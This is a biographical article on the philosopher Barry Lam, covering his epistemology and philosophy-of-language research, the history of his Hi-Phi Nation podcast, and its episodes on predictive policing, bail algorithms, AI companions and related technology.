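# Barry Lam, philosopher and creator of the Hi-Phi Nation podcast

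## Education, university posts and research in philosophy

Barry Lam is an American philosopher and a professor at the University of California, Riverside. He also hosts and produces Hi-Phi Nation, a podcast in which he starts with a reported story and examines the philosophical problem in it. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are most likely to know him from the podcast, which has run episodes on AI and on algorithms in policing and bail.

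Lam accepted a tenured offer from UC Riverside in 2022, according to *Lam from Vassar to UC Riverside*, a notice on the philosophy profession blog Leiter Reports. Older interviews and profiles therefore describe him as a Vassar philosopher. He was still a professor at Riverside in October 2025, according to *RSVP for Philosophy That Tells a Story* (2025), UC Merced's sign-up page for a talk.

Lam earned a BA in philosophy and English from UC Irvine in 2001 and a PhD in philosophy from Princeton in January 2007, according to his Vassar College faculty profile, *Barry Lam*. By the end of his second year at Irvine, he had decided to become an academic and was choosing between his two subjects. He told Sosis (2018), in *What It's Like to Be a Philosopher*, that he picked philosophy because he liked its "rigor and standards" and couldn't relate to the scholarship of the English graduate students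 who were teaching him. He also learned radio at Irvine, where he had his own show on KUCI, the student station, and served as its program director, training director and general manager. He told UC Irvine (2017) that those years explain much of his ease with production equipment, though he still rated himself "terrible for live radio".

He then spent 16 years at Vassar, a liberal arts college in New York State, according to Hi-Phi Nation's *About Hi Phi Nation*. In *Up and Comer*, Soper (2008) profiled him as an assistant professor who taught Problems of Philosophy and Philosophy of Science and was planning a course with the psychologist Jan Andrews on how language lets a mind generate infinitely many thoughts. Lam told Soper that he was a conversationalist rather than a lecturer and tried to tie philosophical issues to "concrete, specific cases". He later became an associate professor and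 chaired the department, according to *Barry Lam*, a biography on Wi-Phi, a site of short philosophy videos.

His research in these years was technical and had little to do with public affairs. Part of it was in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and the rest was in the philosophy of language. His colleague Douglas Winblad told Soper that Lam was developing objections to the nearly orthodox view that many words change their meaning with context. Two pieces of work from around 2010 illustrate how he argued.

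### Whether to budge when an equal disagrees

Epistemologists call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. On the Equal Weight view, peers who disagree should each give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, which in practice means adopting a position midway between the two. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* argues briefly that an opinion can't be more rational merely because it is mine, just as an action can't be more moral merely because it is mine. Opponents think a rational person may keep their original opinion.

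Lam (2010), in *Calibrated Probabilities and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, a talk at UC Irvine, approached the dispute through track records. He first asked which policy makes a person more reliable, and only then what rationality requires. He used two measures of reliability, calibration and the Brier score. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average, over many predictions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better.

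Lam argues that whether averaging your view with a peer's makes you more reliable than keeping your own depends on how reliability is measured. If it is measured by calibration, peers are common, and averaging generally makes you less reliable. Peers are much rarer under the Brier score, but averaging with them always makes you more reliable.

A made-up example with two weather forecasters shows how both results can hold. In their town it rains on half the days. One forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain every morning. The other always knows whether it will rain, and says 100% before a rainy day and 0% before a dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, so by that measure they are peers. If they split the difference, they will say 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry one. Both will then be badly calibrated, because it will rain every time they say 75% and never when they say 25%.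 By the Brier score they were never peers, since the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores a perfect 0.

For two people who do have equal Brier scores, averaging can't hurt. Let them give an event the probabilities a and b, and let t be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

((a + b)/2 − t)² = ½(a − t)² + ½(b − t)² − ¼(a − b)²

The left side is the penalty for the compromise, and the right side is the average of the two separate penalties minus an amount that grows with the disagreement. So over a run of predictions, the compromise gets a lower penalty than either party, provided they disagreed at least once.

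The example of the forecasters is also a reason to distrust calibration as a test of who one's equals are, because it ranks someone who knows nothing about tomorrow level with someone who knows everything. If that is right, Lam's results favour compromise, but of a kind people could seldom make, because Brier peers are rare and recognising one would take a long record. *On the rationality of belief-invariance in light of peer disagreement* (Lam, 2011), a 39-page paper in *The Philosophical Review*, also addresses the question. Belief-invariance means leaving one's belief unchanged.

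### What Cantonese speakers take a name to refer to

Lam's best-documented dispute was over an experiment based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Kurt Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that Gödel had stolen the proof from a man called Schmidt, and asked whom people would then be talking about when they said "Gödel". Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whoever fits the description that speakers attach to it, which here would be Schmidt. Kripke thought it obvious that people would still be talking about Gödel, because a chain of use connects their use of the name to the original naming. Most philosophers of language came to share this causal-historical view.

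Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, Cross-Cultural Style*, presented the story to students at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong. According to the round figures in Rusu's *Reference, Intuition, and Intuition about Reference* (2019), about 60% of the American students sided with Kripke, compared with about 30% of the Hong Kong students. The researchers concluded that if intuitions about names vary with culture, philosophers can't treat their own as evidence about how names work in general.

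Lam (2010), in *Are Cantonese-speakers really descriptivists*, proposed a simpler explanation, which was that the Hong Kong students had read the story in English, their second language. He wrote three new stories and gave them to 69 participants, in English to native English speakers and in Cantonese to native Cantonese speakers from an immigrant community in Southern California. He asked them whom a name referred to and whether a sentence containing the name was true. In one story, a group of people know nothing about Shakespeare except that he wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. In fact a German called Spencer wrote the play and died, and Shakespeare found it and published it as his own. Asked whether these people mean Shakespeare or Spencer when they say "Shakespeare", the Cantonese speakers tended to answer Shakespeare, as the English speakers did.

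Lam also guessed at what had gone wrong in Hong Kong. Readers working in a second language may have taken "Gödel" as shorthand for a description, in the way that "Jack the Ripper" refers to whoever committed the Whitechapel murders.

In *Semantic intuitions* (2010), Machery, Deutsch and colleagues answered Lam with new data in the same journal, *Cognition*. Of 71 Hong Kong students who read the Gödel story in Chinese, 61% still chose the descriptivist answer. Of 82 Americans who read it in English, 62.2% chose the causal-historical one. The researchers also ran Lam's Shakespeare story in Hong Kong, in English, and 18 of 19 participants answered Shakespeare. All ten people who read a version translated back from Lam's Cantonese said the same. People in Hong Kong mostly gave descriptivist answers to the Gödel story and causal-historical answers to the Shakespeare story, whichever language they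 read. This is strong evidence against the language explanation. It also rules out the possibility that Lam's participants answered like Americans because they lived in California.

So the difference probably lay in the stories, and Machery and colleagues thought that Lam's was at fault. His story mentions "a group of people" who know only one thing about Shakespeare, which suggests that everyone else knows more. A descriptivist could then rely on the fuller public description (author of *Hamlet*, *Macbeth* and so on), which Shakespeare still fits. Lam's question also offered "Shakespeare" and "Spencer" as the possible answers, which makes it almost obvious who Shakespeare is. The Gödel question avoids this by asking about "the person who got hold of the manuscript". Lam was one of the referees they thanked. He objected that their first point works only for one version of descriptivism, on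 which a name refers to whoever fits most of what competent speakers believe about its bearer. He thought there were good arguments against that version that don't rest on intuitions. Machery and colleagues accepted that they were assuming this version, but doubted that the arguments against it succeed.

Their answer to the Jack the Ripper idea seems to me the harder one to get around, though Lam's defenders may disagree.

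Treating "Gödel" as a name like "Jack the Ripper" is the same as having a descriptivist intuition about it, so Lam's proposal redescribes the cultural difference without removing it.

Later work has contradicted Lam's view on language and partly supported his view on the stories. In *What is in a Name*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) tested adults and seven-year-olds in the United States and China with a story about a dog that gets the credit for a race it lost. The causal-historical view fitted 65% of the American adults' answers and 48% of the Chinese adults'. Among the children, the figures were 60% and 37%. Second-language English can't explain the gap between the countries, because all participants were tested in their native language.

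van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, then pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants, Lam's among them. Westerners were 1.18 times as likely as East Asians to give the causal-historical answer, and 1.36 times as likely when the researchers counted only Gödel stories in the original design. In the other stories they found no cultural difference. Results also scattered so widely that a new study using a mixture of stories could easily find nothing. Lam had warned that different answers to a story might not reflect different intuitions about names, and that warning has held up better than his explanation in terms of language.

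### The turn to public philosophy

In fall 2015, on his first sabbatical after tenure, Lam set aside about five unfinished papers, he told Sosis, and began work on the podcast. According to Vassar College's *A New Way of Doing Philosophy* (2017), he concentrated on knowledge and rationality at Princeton and for most of his first ten years at Vassar, but his focus had changed in the previous 18 months. His faculty profile describes his early research as being in epistemology and the philosophy of language, and says that in recent years he has been drawn to "moral, political, or public policy issues". His eight videos for Wi-Phi are all about crime and punishment, though one, on proportioning verdicts and punishments to the evidence, is still recognisably epistemology.

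His profile mentions his attraction to the new subjects but doesn't explain it, and the dates don't show whether that interest led to the podcast or came from it. Tenure may have made the move safer. Lam told Sosis in 2018 that academics who do public-facing work face ridicule in their own fields, and that the work doesn't count for hiring, tenure or promotion. But he was describing the profession, not explaining his own choice.

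Public philosophy is philosophical work made for people outside the discipline. In what he called a "boring Marxist analysis", Lam said it differs from academic philosophy because people produce the work that gets them jobs, publications and invitations, and academic incentives favour work that resembles the rest of the field. He thought this was probably good for most professional philosophers, who aren't going to set a new agenda. Riverside gave him a tenured post to focus on what he called "public-facing philosophy", four years after he had said that such work counted for nothing. In spring 2023 he was also a visiting professor at Princeton, where he taught a course called Podcast Production and Public Philosophy.

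Lam has since tried to bring other philosophers into this kind of work. He is associate director of the Marc Sanders Foundation, a philosophy charity, and runs its program that trains philosophers to write and broadcast for the public. According to the foundation's *Philosophy in Media Initiative*, 264 people applied for the first fellowships, in 2021–22. The fellows attended workshops on podcasting, opinion pieces or long magazine articles, with teachers from *The New York Times*, *The New Yorker* and public radio. A three-year grant from the Mellon Foundation, with further money from the Sloan Foundation and Princeton, pays for a second round from 2024 to 2026, which adds trade books. The program also holds sessions where philosophers pitch ideas to editors. At one, producers from the radio show *Radiolab* heard from philosophers whose interests ranged from trust in the police to consciousness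 and morality in AI.

The help is modest compared with what Lam had. He says in *Philosopher and Podcaster Barry Lam interviewed by Alex King* that fellowships freed him from teaching for three of the podcast's first four years, and that the people who bring him ideas for shows rarely have such time off. In 2025 the Marc Sanders Foundation offered each fellow $1,500 and room and board for a three-day workshop, but did not cover travel.

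## How Hi-Phi Nation was founded and came to Slate

Lam traces Hi-Phi Nation to a conversation at West Point, the US Army's academy, which he dates to 2012 or 2013. He met about a dozen soldiers there who had served in wars and wanted to become philosophers. They told him how combat had changed their thinking about the morality of war, and he thought it would make "a great episode for a show", he said in *Following*, an interview for Princeton's alumni magazine (Tomlinson, 2017). But when he finished the first season in 2017, he wrote on the show's blog that he had wanted to make a story-driven philosophy show for almost seven years, so the soldiers probably gave him a subject for a project he already had in mind.

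No existing show would have run their story. Radio documentaries and podcasts such as *Freakonomics Radio* and *Invisibilia* used stories to explain economics and psychology, and Lam told Vassar College that most of these shows' insights came from the social and life sciences. The many philosophy podcasts, including *Philosophy Bites* and *Very Bad Wizards*, were interviews or discussions, which Lam thought appealed mainly to people who already cared about a question such as free will. He wanted to make a narrative podcast, built from reported scenes, interviews and narration, because it could reach people who didn't. He had also seen *Freakonomics* draw students into economics and hoped for something similar. He told Chronogram, a Hudson Valley magazine, that the public has to feel that philosophers offer an insight, "versus just arguing endlessly amongst themselves".

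He made one episode during his sabbatical and used it to apply for fellowships. Duke University gave him one for 2016–17 through Humanities Writ Large, a program that brought in professors from liberal arts colleges. Duke expected him to produce audio and didn't require a book or research papers. He moved his family to North Carolina and built a makeshift studio in his Duke office. He told Odland in *An Interview with Hi-Phi Nation's Barry Lam* that college radio hadn't taught him interviewing, digital editing or scoring, so he had to learn them from scratch. Money was short, so he looked first for people within driving distance.

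The ten-episode first season began on 24 January 2017, and Humanities Writ Large's *Hi-Phi Nation* confirms that Lam produced it at Duke. The fellowship mainly gave him time. The following year he was teaching at Vassar again, and the second season came out at about an episode a month.

### How an episode is made

Lam usually starts with a philosophical question and then looks for a story centered on it, although the story comes first in the finished episode.

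The first episode, "The Wishes of the Dead", is about Milton Hershey, the chocolate manufacturer. According to UC Irvine, his charitable trust tied his businesses to a trade school for white male orphans without disabilities. The trust rests on an assumption that few people question when they read a will, that an owner's wishes should keep directing money after the owner's death. Hershey's case makes the assumption look odd, because he meant his instructions to hold for centuries. Hi-Phi Nation's *The Wishes of the Dead* (2017), the episode's web page, says that trillions of dollars in the US economy go to carrying out the wishes of people who died long ago. Lam then asks why the living give the dead so much power. Bookmate's *The Wishes of the Dead* lists the philosophers James Stacey Taylor and Barbara Baum Levenbook and the legal scholar Ray Madoff among the guests.

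Part of the problem is what philosophers call posthumous harm, which is harm done to a person by something that happens after their death. If death is the end of a person, nobody seems to be left to suffer when trustees ignore the instructions. A common reply is that people can be harmed without knowing it, for example when a friend gives away their secret. Even if this reply works and the wishes of the dead count for something, it doesn't show that they should outweigh the needs of living children, generation after generation.

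Lam told Odland that he had "a very clear thesis" to push and chose the Hershey story from countless candidates. He proposed policy changes in a bonus episode with Madoff and later wrote an opinion piece on the subject for *Aeon*, an online magazine. A story chosen this way can show vividly what a principle leads to, but it is weaker evidence of how common the problem is, since Lam was looking for a striking case.

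Lam explained his working method to King during the fifth season:

1. He reads a paper or interviews a philosopher for an hour or more, which gives him about 15 pages of transcript.
2. He looks for a story in news alerts, books, footnotes and court cases, and tries to find someone who was part of it. If nobody will talk, he moves on.
3. He interviews that person at similar length, and sometimes one or two others. A typical episode has four voices, though a few have more than twenty.
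4. He highlights the best parts of the transcripts, pastes them into one document and tries to make a single narrative of the story and the philosophy. He finds this the hardest part.
5. He cuts the audio, writes narration around it and adds music, partly to give listeners room to think.
6. An editor at Slate comments on the full draft, and often friends or his wife do too.

Lam once spent six hours writing a seven-minute explanation of a paper that he teaches in 75 minutes, and he still wasn't happy with it.

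Some episodes begin without a thesis. For the one on love, Lam recorded mothers of children of different ages before he knew what philosophy he wanted, then asked two philosophers who worked on love to respond. Their work didn't quite address what the mothers had said, so he had to fit the philosophy to the recordings.

"The Name of God", from February 2017, drew on a subject Lam knew from his own research. Wheaton, an evangelical college, suspended a professor who had worn a hijab in solidarity with Syrian refugees, and she eventually lost her job. The dispute was over whether Christians and Muslims worship the same God, and Lam connected it to the difference between naming a thing and describing it, which is also the issue in the Gödel experiments. If "God" works as Kripke thought names do, Christians and Muslims could be talking about one being while disagreeing about nearly everything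 else. If the word stands for a description, a large enough disagreement could mean that they are talking about different beings, or that one group is talking about nothing.

Lam narrates every episode, so it can be hard to tell his opinions from his guests'. He gave a talk at Duke about whether a narrator should be "an impartial communicator, a bloviator, something in between". He does offer his own views, though he wrote on Hi-Phi Nation's blog that he rarely expresses a strong one. He made an exception for a second-season episode on addiction and free will, "partly out of principle, partly out of personal experience". He examined whether courts should punish addicts for relapsing, given that nobody punishes a diabetic for being ill.

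Reporting also brought an obligation Lam hadn't faced in academic work. The soldiers in an early episode worried about how he would portray them. In Hi-Phi Nation's *Better Story, Harder Philosophy*, he says that this left him torn and that others might have decided differently. He points out that philosophers are not always in direct contact with the people their work may affect.

### Money and listeners

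After the Duke year, Lam had to find funding from several other sources. The credits on Hi-Phi Nation's website list the National Endowment for the Humanities, the Whiting Foundation, the Frances Fergusson Technology Fund and the Eleanor Nims Brink fund. Listeners donated through Patreon and PayPal, some giving a dollar a month, and the eyewear company Warby Parker sponsored the show during its second season. In January 2018 Lam was still applying for grants and was being turned down for many of them.

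All the early audience figures come from Lam. On the first episode's anniversary, he wrote that it had been downloaded 742 times on its first day and 60,000 times in its first year. He estimated that the show had about 20,000 subscribers, based on how many downloads new episodes received within a month. Episodes eventually reached about 50,000 downloads each, and the total was well over half a million. These figures are consistent, since ten episodes at 50,000 each come to half a million. However, downloads overstate listening because podcast apps fetch many episodes that nobody plays.

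Before the launch, Lam said that 50,000 listeners by the end of the season would exceed his expectations. He called the first year's result "not huge", but pretty good for one person working alone.

### The agreement with Slate

In 2017 Lam told Discover Pods' *Podcast Spotlight* that he hoped a prominent network would eventually pick up *Hi-Phi Nation*. Critics at Slate, an online magazine with its own podcast network, had already discussed a couple of episodes that June on their podcast *Culture Gabfest*. In mid-2018 Lam joined Slate editor Gabriel Roth on another Slate show to talk about *King Lear*.

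Lam and Slate announced a deal in November 2018. Slate would distribute Hi-Phi Nation from its third season, promote it and help find sponsors, according to *Philosophy Breaks Into the Podcast Big League* (2018), a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Slate's paying members would also get a second show, in which Lam would discuss each episode's issues with philosophers. Lam expected the Slate name to help him get guests. He remained the owner, host and sole producer, and kept working from the attic of a Vassar building, "with total freedom but also little budget".

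Slate's influence on the episodes seems to have been modest. Lam told King that he was in effect a freelancer there, and that he valued its editors because they weren't philosophers and could tell him when he was being boring. He also said the show had grown most in its first year, before the deal. Slate may still have made it easier to keep going, as Lam had hoped. By 2023 he no longer made every episode alone, and two of that year's six had co-producers.

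In his announcement on Hi-Phi Nation's blog, Lam called the show "the very first philosophy podcast" on any major podcast network, public or private. That is wrong if public broadcasters count, as his wording suggests they do. ABC Radio National, part of Australia's public broadcaster, has aired *The Philosopher's Zone* since 2005 and also releases it as a podcast. Lam's narrower claim in the same sentence, that his was the only narrative philosophy show on a major network, is more plausible because *The Philosopher's Zone* is mainly conversation. He told King more cautiously that, as far as he knew, his was the only prominent show of its kind on a US network. He said Britain had similar shows, as did Australia to some extent.

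### Reception

Published opinion of the show has been almost entirely favourable, but much of it came from people connected to Lam or the show. Daily Nous called it "public-facing philosophy at its best". Its editor had supported the show since before the launch, when Lam sent him rough cuts. Roth called it "sneaky-smart" in the press release for Slate's deal. Lam linked to the *Culture Gabfest* discussion on Hi-Phi Nation (2017) and described it as critical and very insightful. A listener who commented there heard "pretty unanimous high praise". Lam also cites good reviews in *The Guardian* and the *Huffington Post*. When *The Guardian* later wanted 150 words from a fan, he asked his blog's readers to write them.

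Two reviewers with no obvious stake also liked it. Discover Pods found it excellently produced and easy to follow on complex topics. Chronogram said it was what Ira Glass, the host of *This American Life*, would make if he were a philosophy professor. Lam has said that anyone listening will hear the influence of Glass's show almost immediately.

The doubts were milder, such as one Daily Nous reader's fear that Slate would bring a "slickness and professionalism" that would make the show less charming. Lam criticizes the show more harshly than the reviewers did. He told King that every episode has moments that make him cringe, and that he does the philosophy well but the storytelling less well.

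### Six seasons and a promised seventh

| Season | Began | Episodes | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 January 2017 | 10 | Mixed |
| 2 | 31 October 2017 | 10 | Mixed |
| 3 | 31 January 2019 | 10 planned | Mixed, opening with algorithms in policing and bail |
| 4 | 2 May 2020 | 8 | Crime and punishment |
| 5 | 16 October 2021 | 10 | Mixed, with four episodes on the philosopher David Lewis |
| 6 | 11 April 2023 | 6 | The future, including AI |

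Lam had wanted to make the fourth season since he started the show. He planned to follow criminal justice from the drafting of laws to the release of prisoners, examining the philosophical problems at each stage. Several episodes deal with discretion, the authority to decide a case on its merits. According to the episode descriptions on Metacast's *Hi-Phi Nation*, one covers police powers to stop and search cars, and another covers prison officials' power to keep people in solitary confinement. Lam also wanted to make an episode on defendants who blame a "violence gene", but never did.

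He put together the fifth season during the pandemic, using interviews about Lewis that he had recorded in Australia and with Lewis's widow, Steffi. He produced the sixth season at Princeton. Hi-Phi Nation (2023) described its subject as "philosophy, ethics, and futurism". The sixth season ended on 16 May 2023.

The show then released no new episodes for about three years. Podfriend's listing for *Hi-Phi Nation* has only one item after the sixth season, an advertisement, dated 13 May 2026, for another Slate podcast. The player on the show's website also has a trailer called "Season 7: Coming Soon!" and repeats of two old episodes, "The Illusionist" and "The Name of God". The trailer isn't in Podfriend's listing, so it must have come out after mid-May 2026.

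The show has become active again since the summer. Podstatus' *Hi-Phi Nation* lists 75 items in the feed, compared with Podfriend's 64, and dates the newest to 3 November 2026. It gives no title for that item, which could be a new episode or another repeat, so it isn't clear whether the seventh season has begun.

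## What the episodes on algorithms and AI say

Lam opened his first season with Slate, in early 2019, with two episodes on statistical algorithms in American criminal justice. The first, *The Precrime Unit*, is about predictive policing, in which police use past data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it, and send officers accordingly. The second is about bail. The software in both is simple by today's standards, and much of it just adds up points. Making it more sophisticated would not resolve Lam's main question, which was whether a forecast can justify treating someone as a suspect.

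"The Precrime Unit" begins in December 2018 at a meeting of the civilian commission that oversees the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). The commissioners voted 4–0 to accept $35,000 to turn a conference room into a center for analyzing and sharing police data. Eleven people spoke against it, many of them from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. According to the show notes for the 2019 episode, Lam spent a week with the coalition in Skid Row. He says supporters hoped impartial data would replace human prejudice, while the coalition thought the objectivity was a cover for controlling racial minorities.

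The title comes from *Minority Report*, a film in which police arrest people for murders that psychics have foreseen. Lam thinks the film focuses on the wrong problem. Its concern is that people have free will and that the psychics might be wrong, and its victims and culprits are affluent and white. Real programs target property crime, drug dealing and gang shootings, mostly in poor and nonwhite neighborhoods, and he thinks they raise philosophical problems more basic than free will.

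### Forecasting where crime will happen

Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who spent years observing the LAPD, explains to Lam how the commercial program PredPol works. It uses the time, place and type of past crimes, counting recent ones more heavily, to mark the 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map where property crime is most likely. Officers get the boxes at the start of a shift and drive to them when they have no calls to answer. They may catch a thief, but much of the purpose is to deter crimes such as car theft by having a patrol car there. Brayne says the more you learn about this approach, the less it seems to differ from what police did before. The coalition agrees and sees that similarity as a fault.

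According to Lam, PredPol uses the model geologists use to forecast aftershocks. An earthquake makes others more likely nearby, and the added risk fades with time. In a made-up example, each burglary adds 8 points to a box's score, and the addition halves every week. A box with one burglary today scores 8, while a box with three burglaries three weeks ago scores 3 because each now counts for one point. Officers therefore go to the first box.

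Advocates point out that PredPol uses no data on anyone's race, age, gender or criminal record. Its equations are in academic journals, so outsiders can inspect them more easily than a police officer's hunches. Lam says it isn't clear why an earthquake model works for crime, but that this is partly the point of such tools: "If a forecast is accurate, it doesn't matter why."

Flora Salim, a machine-learning researcher, and her colleagues tried to forecast crime from people's movements. They used anonymous records from Brisbane and New York City of check-ins on Foursquare, an app for finding restaurants and other places. The records let a computer work out whether a place attracts regulars or newcomers, and whether its visitors usually go to the same sorts of places. Lam describes the experiment in two stages:

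1. In training, the researchers gave the computer check-ins and crime reports from the same period, and it looked for patterns that went with assault, unlawful entry or drug dealing.
2. In testing, they gave it new check-ins, asked where each kind of crime would happen in the next three hours, and compared its answers with the actual reports. PredPol forecasts a day ahead.

Crime was more likely where a place was losing popularity, where its visitors were newer or less frequent, and where their check-in histories were more varied.

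Lam once gave two lectures on this research. He told the first audience the real result, that crime falls as a place becomes more popular, and they immediately explained it by saying that criminals avoid witnesses. He told the second audience the opposite, and they explained it just as quickly by saying that crowds give criminals more opportunities. Lam concludes that people are good at producing explanations and at being convinced by them, whether or not they are true, while machines only predict.

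The story is a fair warning against trusting an explanation because it sounds right, but a weaker argument for doing without explanations. If nobody knows why check-ins are correlated with crime, nobody can tell whether the pattern will hold when different people use the app or police patrol different areas.

The most serious objection to forecasting where crime will happen is that police produce much of the data. *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*, published in e-flux, argues that police records send officers back to the poor neighborhoods they have always patrolled. Lam raises the same worry and adds that police have conflicting incentives that can make their data less accurate.

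If two neighborhoods each have 100 drug deals a month and police patrol the first twice as heavily, they might record 20 deals there and 10 in the second. If they then assign patrols in proportion to those records, the first neighborhood will again get twice the patrols and produce twice the records, and police will never learn from the data that both have the same number of deals.

This objection applies more to some crimes than others. Police mostly learn of drug deals by looking for them, but burglary victims usually call the police. The objection is therefore weaker for PredPol, which forecast property crime, although people who distrust the police may not call. The Foursquare method doesn't avoid the problem either. Lam says it produced accurate forecasts without crime histories, but the computer still learned what to look for from crime reports.

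Lam also worries about how much data the public will let such systems use. A sociologist has proposed putting Fitbits on police officers to predict which are likely to panic and use force. Lam thinks surveillance is more likely to target poor people, because officials, police and wealthy suburbs usually win fights over who gets watched. He thinks the main question is how much of poor people's privacy the affluent will give up for their own safety.

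### Scoring individuals

Another Los Angeles program, Operation LASER, gave people points for arrests, recorded stops, parole or probation, and links to gangs. Police used the totals to identify likely repeat offenders. The program's designer declined to be interviewed, so Lam offered to "charitably reconstruct" the reasoning. On this account, a very small number of people commit much of a neighborhood's crime, and removing them precisely makes the area safer with less harm to everyone else. Under the same reasoning, the program is race-neutral because its formula uses only data that correlate with future crime. If it selects only young black and brown men, that is because only they meet its race-neutral conditions.

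Lam is presenting someone else's argument here, and he turns next to the objections. A critic on the episode replies that in 2017, Los Angeles police both stopped and arrested black people five times as often as white people. Data on stops and arrests can therefore act as a proxy for race, standing in for it in a formula that leaves it out.

The designer's imagined answer has some force against this, because a correlation with race doesn't prove that a measure is a bad guide to crime. But the answer works only if the points track what people do, and Lam argues that many of them track what police do. An officer who wants to give someone points can start a conversation and record it. Officers have just as much discretion over gang links. Lam lived next to gang members when he was young and rode the bus with them, and he asks whether an officer would have given the points to "the skinny Asian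 neighbor or the Latino neighbor".

American police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest, and both are supposed to rest on facts about that person. Lam asked Brayne whether she had seen police arrest people because of a prediction. She hadn't. She mostly saw consensual stops, in which an officer starts a conversation that the other person may legally walk away from. Someone on parole or probation isn't as free to leave, and the officer may notice something during the conversation that does justify questioning. Police can therefore use the score to choose whom to approach without using it as the legal grounds for holding them.

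Lam then asked why a high score shouldn't be enough on its own. Brayne answered by asking whether the same action is more suspicious if you do it inside a predictive box.

If the forecasts are any good, the same behavior is statistically more suspicious inside a box than outside it. Suppose 1 in 50 people hanging around parked cars inside the box is a thief, compared with 1 in 500 outside it, and thieves peer into car windows ten times as often as other people. When an officer sees someone do this, the odds that the person is a thief rise from 1:49 to 10:49 inside the box, a probability of about 17%, and from 1:499 to 10:499 outside it, or about 2%.

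It is harder to say whether police should be allowed to act on the difference. Five out of six people whom officers stopped for peering into cars inside the box would be innocent, and they would face more suspicion than people elsewhere because of crimes others had committed nearby. A defender of the scores can say that all suspicion relies on generalizations, since peering into a car is suspicious only because of what other people who do it often intend. But people can choose not to peer into cars, while they can't easily avoid living in a high-crime area. This seems a good reason to treat conduct differently from location. It does less to protect someone whose score comes from their own past crimes, since those were conduct too.

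The LAPD dropped LASER in 2019, a few months after the episode came out. It stopped using PredPol in 2020.

### Jailing people on a forecast

Two weeks later, Lam released the Hi-Phi Nation episode *Risky Business* (2019), about risk-assessment algorithms. These formulas score a person's chance of reoffending or missing court, and judges use them in decisions such as bail. Some are little more than a table of points. A speaker on a podcast from The Appeal gave examples such as two points for a previous arrest, three for no fixed address and two for mental health problems.

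Adding points for having no address can make a score misleading. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who ran the Kentucky site of the Bail Project, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients do return to court, because her organization helps them. A formula based on people without that help would overstate her clients' risk. Yet Kentucky had a good reputation for risk assessment. In 2013 it became the first state to pilot the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool developed by the Laura and John Arnold Foundation. In 2016 a group of 67 current and former prosecutors called Kentucky's program "very effective".

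According to the show notes, many people warn that these algorithms are biased or based on bad data, but "the real problems are in fact much deeper". The episode's central question is how many innocent people the state may jail to keep one dangerous person off the streets. The US Supreme Court has refused to answer that question, but using the algorithms in effect answers it.

They do so through the cutoff, the score above which a court holds someone. Suppose a court detains 100 people who each have an 8% chance of offending if released. About 92 of them would not have offended, or 11.5 for each person who would have. If everyone detained has a probability p of offending, this ratio is (1 − p)/p, which falls to 4 at a risk of 20% and 1 at 50%.

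These figures assume that the scores are exactly right. Even if the data had no bias, someone would still have to decide whether 11.5 is too many. The answer should also depend on what the 8% risk refers to, since a missed court date is much less serious than a shooting. Judges who don't use the scores make the same trade-off without stating a number. That is an argument for the algorithms, because the public can at least see the cutoff and dispute it.

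Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor who was a guest on the episode, would set a very high bar for jailing people. She lists a 2021 opinion piece called "Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail" among her publications. In an interview on the Common Law podcast, she attributed 90% of the growth in US jail populations over 20 to 30 years to people awaiting trial. She said the harm pretrial detention does to people whom the law presumes innocent vastly outweighs its benefits.

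According to the show notes, algorithms that reformers see as progress may be leading to more incarceration. That could happen if a court that had released most people with an 8% risk adopted a cutoff of 5%. A high cutoff would reduce incarceration if judges followed it. The other guests were John Raphling and the philosophers Renee Bolinger, Georgi Gardiner and Seth Lazar.

### Chatbots, machine music and gig work

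Lam returned to AI in Hi-Phi Nation's 2023 season on the digital future. The episode *The Digital Future of Grief* tells the story of Justin Harrison, who made an AI version of his mother with her help after her cancer diagnosis. They trained it on her speech patterns and memories so he could keep talking to her after her death. Harrison now runs a company, You, Only Virtual, that aims to offer the same to others. He believes the technology could one day lead to digital immortality.

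The episode asks whether the best AI version of a person could actually be that person. A standard objection is that a company could run two copies at once. They would be two separate things, so they couldn't both be his mother, and neither would be a better candidate than the other. A copy could still comfort him, but that is a separate question for the grief researchers on the episode.

Hi-Phi Nation's *Love in Time of Replika* (2023) is about people in love with AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. Lam talked to Alex Stokes and Rosanna Ramos, who both had AI lovers, and asked the philosophers Ellie Anderson and David Peña-Guzmán what theories of love imply about such relationships. The episode covers whether these attachments are real or illusory, and whether they are good for the people involved.

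An attachment to a chatbot could be real love, involve an illusion and make the person happier, all at once. Unrequited love is real, so a person can love a chatbot that feels nothing. They would be under an illusion if they believed it loved them back, but they might still be happier for it.

In the Hi-Phi Nation episode *Rise of the Music Machines* (2023), Lam looks at software that imitates singers' voices, programs that compose music, and machines that improvise. Two guitarists compete with an AI at improvising solos. The philosophers Robin James and Theodore Gracyk discuss what musical creativity is and whether machines have more or less of it than people. Lam also gives his own opinion of each technology.

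*The Problem with Gig Work* (2023) is the season's closest successor to the 2019 episodes. Willy and Heidi delivered shopping for the app Shipt. In 2020 they realized that Shipt had changed its pay algorithm and that they could no longer tell what a job would pay, or whether they would lose money on it. Calacci and Pentland (2022), who studied the workers' campaign, described the algorithm as "their newly redesigned manager".

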